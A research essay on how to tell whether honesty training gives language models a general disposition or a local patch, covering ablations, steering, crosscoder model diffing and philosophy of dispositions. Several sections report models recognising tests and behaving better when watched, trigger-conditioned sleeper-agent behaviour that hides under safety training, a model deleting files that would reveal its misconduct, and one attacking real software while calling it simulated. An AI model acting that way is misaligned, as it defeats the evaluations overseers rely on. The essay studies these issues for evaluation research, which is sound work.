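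This edit can miss indirect effects. An early layer's update might write along another direction, which a later layer's original weights then convert into the truth signal. Many updates also change how a layer reads activations. For those, $\Delta W - \Delta W \hat v \hat v^\top$ removes the part of the update that responds to the direction $\hat v$, so it tests for one kind of rerouting.

The table shows the result each experiment would give in the toy model, where the full gain is 2 points. It leaves out the average difference for the reason just given.

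| | Stronger truth signal | More weight on truth | Less weight on pressure | Local patch or test recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain left after ablating the direction in both models | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Gain from patching the direction into the untrained model | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain left after removing what the update writes along the direction | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gain left after removing what the update reads from the direction | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

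Ablation alone can't distinguish a stronger signal from one that later layers use more, but combining it with patching can. None of these experiments distinguishes reduced pressure from a local patch or test recognition, so they would need to be repeated with a pressure direction.

### Which of these tests researchers have run

Pandey's ablations in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* are the closest to the ablation test on models trained for honesty. They measured how strongly sycophancy and lying depend on each other's directions, but not whether a held-out gain disappears.

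The clearest examples of the other tests concern traits other than honesty. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code. The study averaged the difference in activations between the fine-tuned and original models on identical prompts, then used the result as a steering vector to induce the same broad misbehaviour. Prakash and colleagues patched activations between checkpoints to study how models track objects in boxes, and Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns to study caving to cues. The same methods should work on an honesty-trained model with open weights.

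Researchers could start with Ackerman's existing honesty-tuned and truth-tuned copies of Llama 2, which would make a good comparison because only the honesty-tuned copy became more honest on unfamiliar tasks. Removing the honesty vector from that copy should eliminate its advantage if the vector caused it. Researchers could infer less about ordinary honesty training from the result, because Ackerman's method directly rewarded movement along the vector.

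### Weight updates as steering vectors

Steering and training may be similar kinds of change. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes both as changes to the equation $Wa + b$, which gives the output of a layer with weights $W$, offset $b$ and input $a$. Steering adds a constant to $b$, which shifts the output by the same amount for every input, while LoRA, a training method, changes $W$, so its effect depends on the input.

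The simplest possible LoRA update shows why the difference matters. It has the form

$$\Delta W a = v\,(u \cdot a),$$

which writes along $v$ by an amount that depends on how well the input matches $u$. If $u \cdot a$ is about the same for every prompt, the update acts like a steering vector. If $u$ picks out the wording of the training prompts, the update is a local patch, even though it writes along the same $v$. And if $u$ is the truth direction, the update responds to whether the model represents a statement as true. Finding that honesty training wrote along an honesty direction would therefore not be enough to show that the model had become honest in general. Researchers would also have to find out what triggers the writing.

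*MetaSteer* (2026) gives a reason to expect DPO in particular to act like steering. For a single choice between two next tokens, the model's preference is the dot product of its final activation and a fixed vector, so the most direct way to strengthen the preference is to shift the activation along that vector. The paper approximates DPO's effect as adding one direction to the activations.

That approximation holds for a fixed pair of tokens, which good honesty data don't have. Pandey's training data pair mistaken users with correct ones, so a constant push towards disagreement would improve responses to the mistaken users but worsen responses to the correct ones. To do well on both, the update has to depend on something that differs between the two groups, which could be a shared truth signal or something narrower.

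Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, measured how much of a weight update a constant vector can capture. They scaled each update by a strength $s$, with 0 for the original model and 1 for the full update, and calculated how fast the activation changes as $s$ rises from zero. If $a(x, s)$ is the activation at strength $s$, averaging over $M$ prompts gives the steering vector

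$$v = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\partial a(x_m, s)}{\partial s}\bigg|_{s=0}.$$

They tested this on three writing styles in three small models. The vectors produced the intended style 46% of the time, compared with 80% for the weight updates themselves, merged into the model, and 27% for a conventional difference-in-means vector. The vectors did worse than the updates partly because they acted at one layer, while the updates acted at all of them.

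The gap also varied with the behaviour. The vectors reached 66% and the updates 94% for bullet points, compared with 20% and 75% for answers built around an elaborate analogy. Adding the same vector every time seems to work better for a uniform change of format than for a change that depends on the answer's subject. Honesty is probably more like the analogies, because the honest answer differs from question to question. If so, adding the average difference to an untrained model might recover only part of an honesty gain, even if training had used a shared direction.

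### Steering compared with honesty tuning on MASK

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* compared steering with LoRRA, the method Ren and colleagues used to train models to imitate steering. Both methods used the same contrast between honest and dishonest prompts. The steering, which was spread over many layers and strongest in the middle ones, raised the MASK score of Llama-3.1-8B from 20.8% to 38.0% and that of Qwen-2.5-7B from 27.0% to 33.9%. LoRRA also improved both models, but by less.

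The trained models did worse even though LoRRA adapters can respond differently to different prompts. This result may reflect tuning more than mechanisms, because the study chose its steering settings using a quarter of MASK and then reported scores on the whole benchmark. The settings mattered a lot, since steering Qwen at only one layer lowered its score to 24.4%.

The paper suggests that steering and fine-tuning complement each other, but comparing them can't establish that. Steering the LoRRA-trained models would be more informative. If training had already moved a model's activations along the honesty direction, further steering should raise scores less than in the original model. If steering raised scores just as much, training probably worked some other way. A model that already scores near the maximum has little room to improve, so the test would suit models whose scores are still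 low, like these two.

### How an ablation can mislead

Removing a direction may leave the honesty gain untouched even if training relied on it, because a backup pathway can take over. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* provides some evidence of this in large models. Replacing the shared heads' output with its average affected sycophancy in Mistral-7B but not in a 70-billion-parameter model, where patching (copying the heads' activations from one run into another) still had a strong effect. The heads could evidently change the answer, but so could other components. Before trusting a null result in a large model, the experimenter should therefore try patching or also remove the likely backups.

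Further training can also create or strengthen another mechanism for the same behaviour. Glass and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the weights of five models, which made them comply with harmful requests. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning then brought back much of the refusal but almost none of what the edit had removed, so the models were refusing by other means. Honest behaviour could return the same way, so a direction that matters at one checkpoint might not matter at the next. Two equally honest models may also use different mechanisms, even if one was trained from the other.

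An ablation can mislead in the opposite way by damaging the model. Xu and colleagues found that as steering gets stronger, the preference for the intended answer rises steadily and then levels off, while output quality is highest near zero steering and declines in both directions. They suggest that later layers can only process activations that resemble those from training. Removing a direction can also push activations out of that range. Suppose activations along a direction average 10 across all situations, and honest and dishonest answers differ by only 1. Setting the value to 0 then changes the activation far more than switching from an honest answer to a dishonest one would. Setting it to 10 removes the difference and keeps the activation in its normal range.

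If the model starts lying after the experimenter ablates the representation, it may just be confused. A confused model may also dodge the question, which MASK would count as honesty. The experimenter needs to check that the model can still answer the same questions without pressure to lie, and to compare the ablation with removing random directions that carry about as much of the activation.

The test format can also produce false effects. Yang and colleagues steered models along a sycophancy direction while the models chose between answers labelled A and B. In one case, steering either toward or away from sycophancy lowered the measured sycophancy. The steering mainly changed the preference for one letter over the other, shifting the odds by a factor of about 30. Swapping the letters on half the questions and scoring each answer under both labels would separate a preference for honesty from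 a preference for the letter A.

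## Searching for all internal differences between the two models

A probe can find only a change that someone thought to look for. If honesty training taught a model to recognize quiz questions, a truth probe might score the same before and after training, and the researcher would never learn why the answers had changed. Model diffing instead compares two checkpoints on a large body of text and lists whatever differs most. The researcher then works out what each difference means.

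### Breaking activations into features

Comparing activations number by number tells a researcher little, because each number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very long list:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Each direction $d_i$ is called a feature, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly it is active (zero for most features), and $b$ is a fixed offset. Training minimises

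$$\mathcal L = \|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\| .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises each active feature in proportion to its contribution, which pushes the network to use as few features as possible.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. To find out what a feature represents, they read the passages that activated it most, then steered the model with it. Some features responded to deception and others to sycophancy. They warn against reading much into the existence of these features, since a model can have features for lying without lying itself.

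Their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so they missed up to 35%. A search through features is therefore incomplete, though it covers much more than a probe does.

The simplest way to diff the two checkpoints is to train a sparse autoencoder on one, run it on both, and rank the features by how much their average activity changed. Like a frozen probe, this method misses concepts that appear only in the other checkpoint.

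### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids this by learning one list of features from both models. It takes the activations $x^0$ and $x^1$ that the old and new models compute for the same text, and combines them into a single set of strengths $f_i$. It then reconstructs each model's activation separately, so every feature has two directions, $d_i^0$ for the old model and $d_i^1$ for the new one. In its original form the loss is

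$$\mathcal L = \|x^0-\hat x^0\|^2 + \|x^1-\hat x^1\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\left(\|d_i^0\| + \|d_i^1\|\right).$$

After training, the lengths of the two directions show which model uses the feature. The usual measure is the relative decoder norm,

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^1\|}{\|d_i^0\| + \|d_i^1\|} .$$

A value near 1 means the feature exists only in the new model, a value near 0 means it exists only in the old one, and 0.5 means both use it equally. The ratio doesn't measure direction, so a feature that rotated during training but kept its length would still score 0.5.

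If training strengthens the truth signal in the earlier toy model from 1 to 3, the ratio is $3/4 = 0.75$. Rerouting changes only how later layers use the signal, so the ratio at this layer stays at 0.5. A local patch could add a detector for training-like prompts, with a ratio near 1. Researchers usually inspect the features with the most extreme ratios, so they would probably find the patch but could easily overlook the stronger signal, which is the change that would best support a claim about honesty.

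### Why an old feature can look new

The penalty in the original loss can mislabel features. Suppose a concept has strength $s$ in one of the models and the crosscoder gives its direction a length $w$, with $f_i$ fixed at 1. That model's share of the loss is

$$(s-w)^2 + \lambda w,$$

which is smallest at $w = s - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. Let $\lambda = 0.4$, and let training raise the strength from 0.2 to 1. The crosscoder gives the new model a length of 0.8 and the old model a length of 0. The ratio is 1, so the feature looks brand new. In fact the old model already had it at a fifth of the strength, and the true ratio is $1/1.2 = 0.83$. For honesty research this is an awkward error, because a truth signal that training had strengthened would look like one that training had created.

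The penalty can also split a concept that both models share. One shared feature with two directions of length 1 adds $\lambda(1+1)$ to the loss. Two separate features, one for each model, add $\lambda + \lambda$, which is the same. So the penalty doesn't favor the shared version, and the crosscoder's output may make it look as if one concept vanished and another appeared.

Minder and colleagues identified both problems in 2025, according to the summary in *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026). The common remedy is BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text. A concept split into two features then takes up two of those places instead of one, and a weak direction no longer shrinks to zero.

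But limiting the number of places creates the opposite bias. Features that help reconstruct both models on ordinary text take most of the places, so a rare feature that only one model has may never get one. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) built a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. Every kind of crosscoder they tested learned those 102 later than the shared ones.

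The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder reserves some features for each model and prevents them from reconstructing the other model's activations. It found more of the concepts that belonged to only one model, but it usually also mislabelled more shared concepts as exclusive. This trade-off is sensible for someone auditing a model for hidden dangers, who can discard false alarms later. It is a bad one for showing that honesty training created a new feature, because the method assigns some features to the new model by design, whether or not the old model had them.

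Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B and found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Steering with this feature increased or decreased censorship. A useful follow-up would be to check whether the honesty training that Casademunt and colleagues applied to a related Qwen model weakens a similar feature.

Another result in the same study makes finding a single honesty feature seem less likely. The study compared a sycophancy direction from Llama, computed without the crosscoder, with all 131,072 crosscoder features. The closest feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.38. A direction that matters for behaviour can evidently be spread over many features. If training moved each of them slightly, none might rank high in a diff.

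### Training a crosscoder on the difference itself

Fine-tuning on a small dataset changes activations little, so an ordinary crosscoder gains almost nothing by representing the change. Kassem and colleagues therefore add a term to the loss that rewards predicting the difference between the models:

$$\mathcal L_\Delta = \Big\|\,(x^1 - x^0) - \sum_{i \in N} f_i\,(d_i^1 - d_i^0)\Big\|^2 .$$

Here $N$ is the 80% of the list set aside for features the models don't share. The researchers also sample 200,000 prompts, have the old model answer half and the new model answer the other half, and run every answer through both models. This gives the training text more examples of what the new model does differently.

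They tested the method on ten models that other researchers had fine-tuned to have a known quirk. Some had learned false facts. One hid a secret word while giving hints about it, another had picked up a preference from sequences of numbers, and several had become broadly misaligned after training on narrow harmful data. For each model, they steered with the three features that had the highest ratios, which could strengthen or suppress the quirk. The method did better than other methods based on sparse autoencoders, and about as well as a much simpler one that averages the difference in activations.

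The model with the secret word comes closest to dishonesty, since it withholds information it has. But all ten quirks were known in advance, which makes it easier to recognise the right feature among the candidates. Researchers studying honesty training don't know in advance which internal change they should find.

### Comparing outputs

A diff can also skip the activations and compare the models' logits, the scores they give every possible next token. *Diff Mining*, which Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, published in August, computes for each token $v$ and each context $x$

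$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{new}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{old}}(x).$$

One method runs both models over ordinary web text, notes which tokens rose most at each position, and counts how often each token appears in these lists. If a model learned about baking, "cake" may keep appearing even when the text is about something else. In models where other researchers had planted hidden biases, one pass found words related to about a third of the biases.

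Logits can also make a rare change visible. Logit diff amplification samples text from

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}}),$$

which exaggerates whatever training changed. Suppose the old model's log-odds of opening with a correction, instead of with agreement, are −3 (a 5% chance) and the new model's are −1 (27%). With $\alpha = 1$ the log-odds become $-1 + 2 = +1$, or 73%, and a tendency that few samples would have shown appears in most of them.

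These methods take little compute and work on large models, but they show which tokens became more likely without identifying the internal mechanism responsible. Strengthening a truth signal and rerouting it could make exactly the same tokens more likely.

### A diff may describe the training data

The strongest feature that Kassem and colleagues found in one of the false-fact models responded to words such as "abortion", "Kansas", "majority" and "turnout". This feature reflects the subject of the training documents, but we learn little from it about what holding a false belief involves for the model. One of the groups of tokens that Kocher and colleagues extracted consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

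Minder and colleagues returned to this problem in 2026. They averaged the difference in the two models' activations on unrelated text and could identify the subject of narrow fine-tuning from the result. Similar traces let Zolfaghari's probes tell fine-tuned versions apart. Minder and colleagues argue that narrowly trained models are unrealistically easy to diagnose. Kocher and colleagues report that mixing unrelated data into the training weakened the traces and made Minder's method less effective, while *Diff Mining* still worked with twice as much unrelated data as fine-tuning data.

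A diff of the model in *Spilling the Beans* would probably list features for school subjects, quizzes and admissions of error at the top, since the training conversations were full of them. Those differences would be real, but they wouldn't explain why the model later admitted favouring American Airlines. The explanation might be a small shift, much further down the list, in a feature that the model uses in a great many situations.

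A better diff would compare the honesty-trained model with a second model trained on the same school subjects in the same format, so that the traces of both largely cancel. The two versions that Chaurasia and colleagues trained fit this almost perfectly, because they shared questions and format but only one of them generalised to hidden goals. Both are versions of GPT-4.1, whose weights are closed, so someone would first have to reproduce the result in an open model. The version that generalised also gave more wrong answers, so some of the remaining differences would concern accuracy.

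### Emergent misalignment as the mirror image

The best evidence that narrow training can act through a shared mechanism comes from emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on different harmful datasets developed similar directions for misalignment, and that a direction taken from one model could suppress the misbehaviour of another. OpenAI's study of persona features the same year traced the effect to features for kinds of character, including a toxic one. According to Kassem and colleagues, OpenAI found that the controlling directions exist before fine-tuning but become reliably active only afterwards. Their own method identified a similar feature, whose top words related to role-play, seduction, cryptocurrency and risky investment. The financial words may be another trace of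 the training data, since risky financial advice is one of the datasets that cause the effect.

So it is plausible that a few hundred honest conversations could strengthen a general feature the model already had. Generalisation from harmful financial advice to other kinds of misbehaviour is a precedent, since these are about as different from each other as a biology quiz is from a secret booking policy.

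The misalignment results are only a partial analogy for honesty training, however. Shifting a model's activations in one fixed direction can produce a toxic character on any subject, but it can't produce honest answers, because those differ from question to question. Honesty training might instead strengthen a feature for an honest character. The model would then really be more honest in many situations, but it might stop being honest when a prompt gave it another character to play, as MASK does when it casts models as company representatives. The misalignment results show that a shared feature can have broad effects, but they don't involve a truth direction, and they don't establish whether there is a shared feature that honesty training could change.

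### Test-recognition features in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The comparison that most challenges the usual interpretation of held-out gains is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025). Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one post-training checkpoint, checked that it also worked on other checkpoints, and used it to compare an early checkpoint with the final model. On scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, several of the features whose activation increased most responded to fake, fictional or machine-generated text. In one set of scenarios, Anthropic measured the features only on the prompts, so the increase there can't have come from the model's remarks about being tested.

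Anthropic then suppressed these features and related directions by steering against them. One of the directions was the activations for a sentence about a test minus those for a sentence about an ordinary conversation. The table shows the results.

| Scenarios | How often the model called it a test | Misaligned actions | With recognition suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic temptations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
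| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

Suppressing ten random features produced no misaligned actions on the synthetic temptations, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the increase. Most of the directions had effects between 0% and 5%, below the maximum. In one case, the model normally refused to delete files that would reveal its own misconduct and didn't mention a test, but it deleted them when the test direction was suppressed.

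Anthropic concludes that test recognition accounts for part of the improvement over earlier models, but how much depends heavily on the scenario. Suppression undid roughly three quarters of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over Sonnet 4 on the synthetic temptations, and perhaps a tenth on research sabotage. These figures could be too high, because they are the strongest effects among 14 directions, at strengths that Anthropic tuned to produce visible changes, or too low, because suppression may have been incomplete. The synthetic temptations also closely resembled scenarios from the model's training, so they are a poor held-out test, and part of the gain on them could be a local patch.

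The "fake or suspicious content" feature responds to false statements and invented terms, and it makes tokens such as "fake" and "fraud" more likely. It could help a model recognise a staged test, but it could equally help the model recognise a falsehood. In that case, the feature's growth would look more like a stronger truth signal, and suppressing it would make the model worse for a different reason. Anthropic thought it unlikely that its directions mixed test recognition with ethics, because none of them seemed to be about good or bad behaviour, but "fraud" comes fairly close. The direction built from the two sentences about tests and conversations avoids this problem, so its effect is better evidence for explanation D, test recognition.

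These findings can be explained without assuming that the model is scheming. Anthropic found no deception or secrecy features among those that changed, and suggests that noticing a test may remind the model of its principles. But a model that needs this reminder can still pass every honesty test and then lie in use. In unsteered runs of an early checkpoint, the features only weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned.

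### Claude Opus 4.5 and the question of an honesty diff

The Sonnet 4.5 experiments mostly concern sabotage and other misconduct. Anthropic's system card for the next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, repeats the suppression on two tests of honesty. In one, a developer instructs the model to mislead a user in a way that would probably harm them. In the other, users hold impossible beliefs and the model has to push back.

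Suppressing some test-recognition directions lowered the scores on both tests. The model more often failed to tell users about the deceptive instructions, though it still didn't give them harmful advice, and it contradicted mistaken users less firmly. But suppressing other test-recognition directions raised the scores, and suppressing random features sometimes changed them just as much. Anthropic infers that test recognition probably has no severe effect on these two tests, which seems fair. The model rarely mentioned being tested in either, so there may have been little recognition to suppress.

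The card also lists the features that grew most during post-training on each test. On the deception test, the second and third were features for prompt injection, an attack that slips unauthorised instructions into a model's input. Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned to refuse to deceive users by treating the developer's request as such an attack. If so, the honesty gain has more to do with whose instructions the model follows than with truth, and it might not extend to lies that nobody told the model to tell. The open-ended search found this pattern, which a truth probe would have missed.

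On the sycophancy prompts, the features that grew included one for hedged replies and one for scientific explanations of supposedly paranormal events, while a feature for appreciation and empathy shrank. Features for factual explanation had also grown in the Sonnet 4.5 diff. When Anthropic amplified the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the model became blunter. Training against sycophancy seems to have changed both tone and content, and these lists can't show which change made the model disagree with users.

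This is the closest any of these studies comes to a diff of an honesty-trained model. None of them compares a model with a copy trained only for honesty or includes a sham run. Post-training changed Opus 4.5 in many ways at once, so a feature's growth on a deception test doesn't show that honesty data caused the growth. The tools for a proper comparison exist, and the open models that Pandey trained against sycophancy are small enough for a crosscoder.

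### Test recognition in 2026

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed the training scenarios that it suspected of teaching the model to recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that an early version mentioned being tested about half as often as Sonnet 4.5 (12.7% against 26.5% without written reasoning). By the end of training, the rate in Anthropic's own tests had risen back to about Sonnet 4.5's level.

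How often a model mentions a test is a poor guide to how often it recognises one. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* summarises the Institute's results for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but volunteered that it was being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A researcher who discarded every transcript that mentioned a test would keep nearly all of those in which the model had noticed the test without saying so.

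Later cards rely more on internal evidence. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, that it mentions tests much more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic judges that the effects on behaviour have so far been modest. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed audit transcripts and a judge scored them. In 43% of transcripts, the internal readings linked the model's recognition of a test to a specific choice it made, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models.

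cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the Mythos card gives almost no estimate of how recognition changed those choices, or even of whether it made them better or worse. That is a fair complaint. The suppression experiments on Sonnet 4.5 gave such an estimate, and a share of transcripts can't replace it.

Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour, so the direction of the effect is still an open question. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident at the Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a cybersecurity test. In simulated reruns, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an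 attack would harm real people. Its remarks about being in a simulation may therefore have been excuses more than beliefs. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count bad behaviour as evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

Training for or against sycophancy may change how a model responds to signs of a test. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, fine-tuned models to be more sycophantic and found them more sensitive to such signs. Perhaps these models were trying to do what researchers seemed to want. If the reverse also holds, anti-sycophancy training could weaken test recognition, and the two explanations of an honesty gain would be hard to tell apart.

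Telling a model that it is in real use does not reliably stop it from suspecting a test. When Baek and colleagues did this, the models still judged between 15% and 55% of interactions to be tests, with higher rates when the prompt was written in the style of an AI researcher. Models could recognize an honesty benchmark written by AI researchers as a test in the same way.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the Institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in reruns of the incident, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Suppressing test recognition in both the old and the new models, with random features as a control, would help to settle this. If the newer models still behaved better, improved training would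 be the likelier explanation.

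## What internal evidence can show about a learned disposition

Saying that honesty training made a model honest implies that the model has a disposition, a stable tendency to act a certain way across many circumstances, including untested ones. How far internal evidence can support this claim depends partly on what would make it true. Philosophers have written extensively about dispositions, often using the fragility of glass as an example.

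### Fragile glasses and honest models

A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. The simplest definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) allows for this by using a conditional. An object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C happened. By this definition, a model is disposed to be honest under pressure if it would tell the truth when pressed to lie.

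The standard counterexamples carry over well to language models. A glass wrapped in packing material wouldn't break if struck, but it still seems fragile, so the packing only masks the disposition. A system prompt that casts an honest model as a liar may mask its honesty in the same way. The opposite problem arises when a dead wire is attached to a device that makes it live just before a conductor touches it. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, so the definition wrongly counts it as live. Similarly, when a model recognizes a test, the test can cause the honesty it was meant to detect.

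One difference is that the device is outside the wire, while a model's ability to recognise tests is in its weights, so one could also say that the model has a narrower disposition to be honest when it thinks someone is testing it. Either way, its test results are a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary use.

The philosopher David Lewis repaired the definition by requiring the object to have an intrinsic property, such as the free electrons in a live wire, that would help cause the behaviour if the object kept that property for long enough. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed instead that an object has a disposition if it would show the behaviour in a suitable proportion of cases. That suits language models, which are usually honest in some cases and not in others. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the proportion is very hard to specify, partly because some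 cases should count for more than others.

This is a practical problem for language models. Suppose a model tells the truth in 99% of situations that look like tests and 60% of those that don't. If both kinds count equally, it is honest about 80% of the time. If only one in a hundred real conversations looks like a test, it is honest in about 60% of them.

### Behaviour and mechanism

On a behavioural view, a disposition is just a pattern of behaviour across circumstances. Many different mechanisms can produce the same pattern, and behavioural tests settle whether a model has the disposition. Schwitzgebel defends a similar account of belief in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, but also counts conscious experience. He compares beliefs to personality traits. A person is an extravert if they act and react as extraverts do, whatever brain states are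 responsible. Similarly, if an alien recoiled from plaid dungarees and thought less of anyone who wore them, we would say it found them hideous, however strange its brain.

Another, more practical argument is that we care what people believe because we want to know what they would do, feel and infer, and that their internal architecture matters to us only because it supports those things. Schwitzgebel suggests a definition of belief for language models that leaves out consciousness. In this sense, a model believes that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently gives that answer when asked, and often includes the fact when it is relevant to something else the model is writing.

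The argument applies at least as well to honesty. If two models would tell the truth in exactly the same situations, one because of a single truth signal and the other because of forty separate habits, a user would have no reason to prefer either. Similarly, we call a glass fragile if it breaks easily when struck, twisted or shaken, without requiring that one mechanism explain all three. So a model could be honest without a shared honesty mechanism.

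*Against dispositionalism* rejects this approach to belief. It holds that beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and that how a mind acquires, stores and changes beliefs determines those relations. But even someone who accepts Schwitzgebel's account can doubt that tests settle what a model believes, because the pattern of behaviour includes what the model would do in situations nobody has tried, and a test suite only samples that pattern.

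Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the problem formally. Let $P_\theta(D)$ be the probability that a model with disposition $\theta$ produces test results $D$. If

$$P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta'}(D)\quad\text{for every possible } D,$$

then the tests can't distinguish $\theta$ from $\theta'$, however differently the two models would behave elsewhere. Good results only narrow the possibilities to a class of dispositions that agree on the tests. In the example of the two models, we simply assumed that they would agree everywhere. With real models, we would have to worry about the forty-first situation, which the shared signal would probably handle and the forty habits might not.

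This is the best argument for a mechanistic view, on which knowing the mechanism justifies predictions about untested situations. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, add that researchers have unusually good access to a model's internals, because they can read and edit every activation. Researchers can't find out what a model believes by offering it bets, as they could with a person, because it can't receive the winnings. Herrmann and Levinstein also said that models showed little behaviour beyond producing text. That is less true now that models work as agents, but anyone with the weights still has equally good access.

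*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) cites Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared. A tester who never used the trigger would see a well-behaved model. The behaviour could survive further safety training, and training against it sometimes taught the model to hide it.

Those who favour behavioural evidence can reply that researchers also need behaviour to find out what a mechanism does. Researchers call something an honesty direction because of its effects on the examples they tried. Assuming that it will have the same effects elsewhere is the same kind of extrapolation as assuming that the model will be honest elsewhere. Zare, writing from the mechanistic side, similarly argues that finding a feature labelled "honesty" doesn't show that it has the right causal role or works in unfamiliar contexts.

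The two views mostly answer different questions. Schwitzgebel's account concerns what a belief or trait is, while the argument from untested situations concerns how to find out whether a model has one. Even if honesty were entirely a matter of behaviour, it would still make sense to look inside the model for evidence about how it would behave in untested situations. An internal finding then matters to the extent that it changes our estimate of how likely the model is to be honest in those situations.

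### A worked example

Suppose a model has become more honest on several held-out tests. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that it learned a general disposition and $L$ the hypothesis that it learned a local patch. Since the gains reached held-out tests, the patch must have a trigger that those tests happen to share with the training data, such as a short factual question. Bayes' rule says how a new finding $E$ changes the odds:

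$$\frac{P(G \mid E)}{P(L \mid E)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(L)} \times \frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid L)}.$$

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the odds start even and the researchers find that the truth direction is unchanged by training. Du and colleagues found that factual truth directions barely change even in full post-training, so this result is likely under either hypothesis, say 0.9. The ratio is 0.9/0.9, or 1, so the odds stay even however precisely the researchers measured the direction.

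Suppose that ablating one direction erases the gains in several held-out domains. This result might have a probability of 0.6 under a general disposition and 0.1 under a local patch. The first figure shouldn't be much higher, because a general disposition could rely on several mechanisms or have backups. If the two explanations started with even odds, the odds are now 6 to 1 in favour of the general disposition, or a probability of 86% if these are the only two possibilities.

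That conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Case | Starting odds | Probability of result under $G$ | Probability of result under $L$ | Final odds, $G$ to $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains disappear, original assumptions | 1 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 to 1 |
| Gains disappear, no control for general disruption | 1 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Gains disappear, general dispositions usually use many mechanisms | 1 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 to 1 |
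| Gains disappear, researchers start out sceptical | 1 to 6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 to 1 |
| Gains survive, original assumptions | 1 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1 to 2.25 |

The original result favors the hypothesis mostly because its probability under a local patch is only 0.1. That low probability depends on comparing the ablation with the removal of random directions. Without this control, the gains may have disappeared because the ablation disrupted the model. The result would then be fairly likely even under a local patch, and would barely change the odds.

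Multiplying the odds across the three domains to get $6^3$, or 216 to 1, would overstate the evidence, because an ablation that disrupts the model would probably disrupt it in all three domains at once.

Behavioural tests can be put on the same scale. Suppose the researchers add a test in a format unlike any they have used, and a model with a general disposition passes it with probability 0.9, while one with a local patch passes with probability 0.3. One pass gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a general disposition. Passing two such tests gives 9 to 1 if the results are independent, which is stronger evidence than the ablation provides, and the tests probably take less work. If a local patch is the only worry, the behavioural view is about right.

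Passing new tests is much less convincing evidence of a general disposition to honesty if the model might recognise tests. A model that is honest only when it recognises a test would pass as often as one with the general disposition, as long as it recognised the tests. Each pass would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so even a thousand passes would not change the odds between the two explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would have to look inside the model, disguise their tests very well or watch the model in real use.

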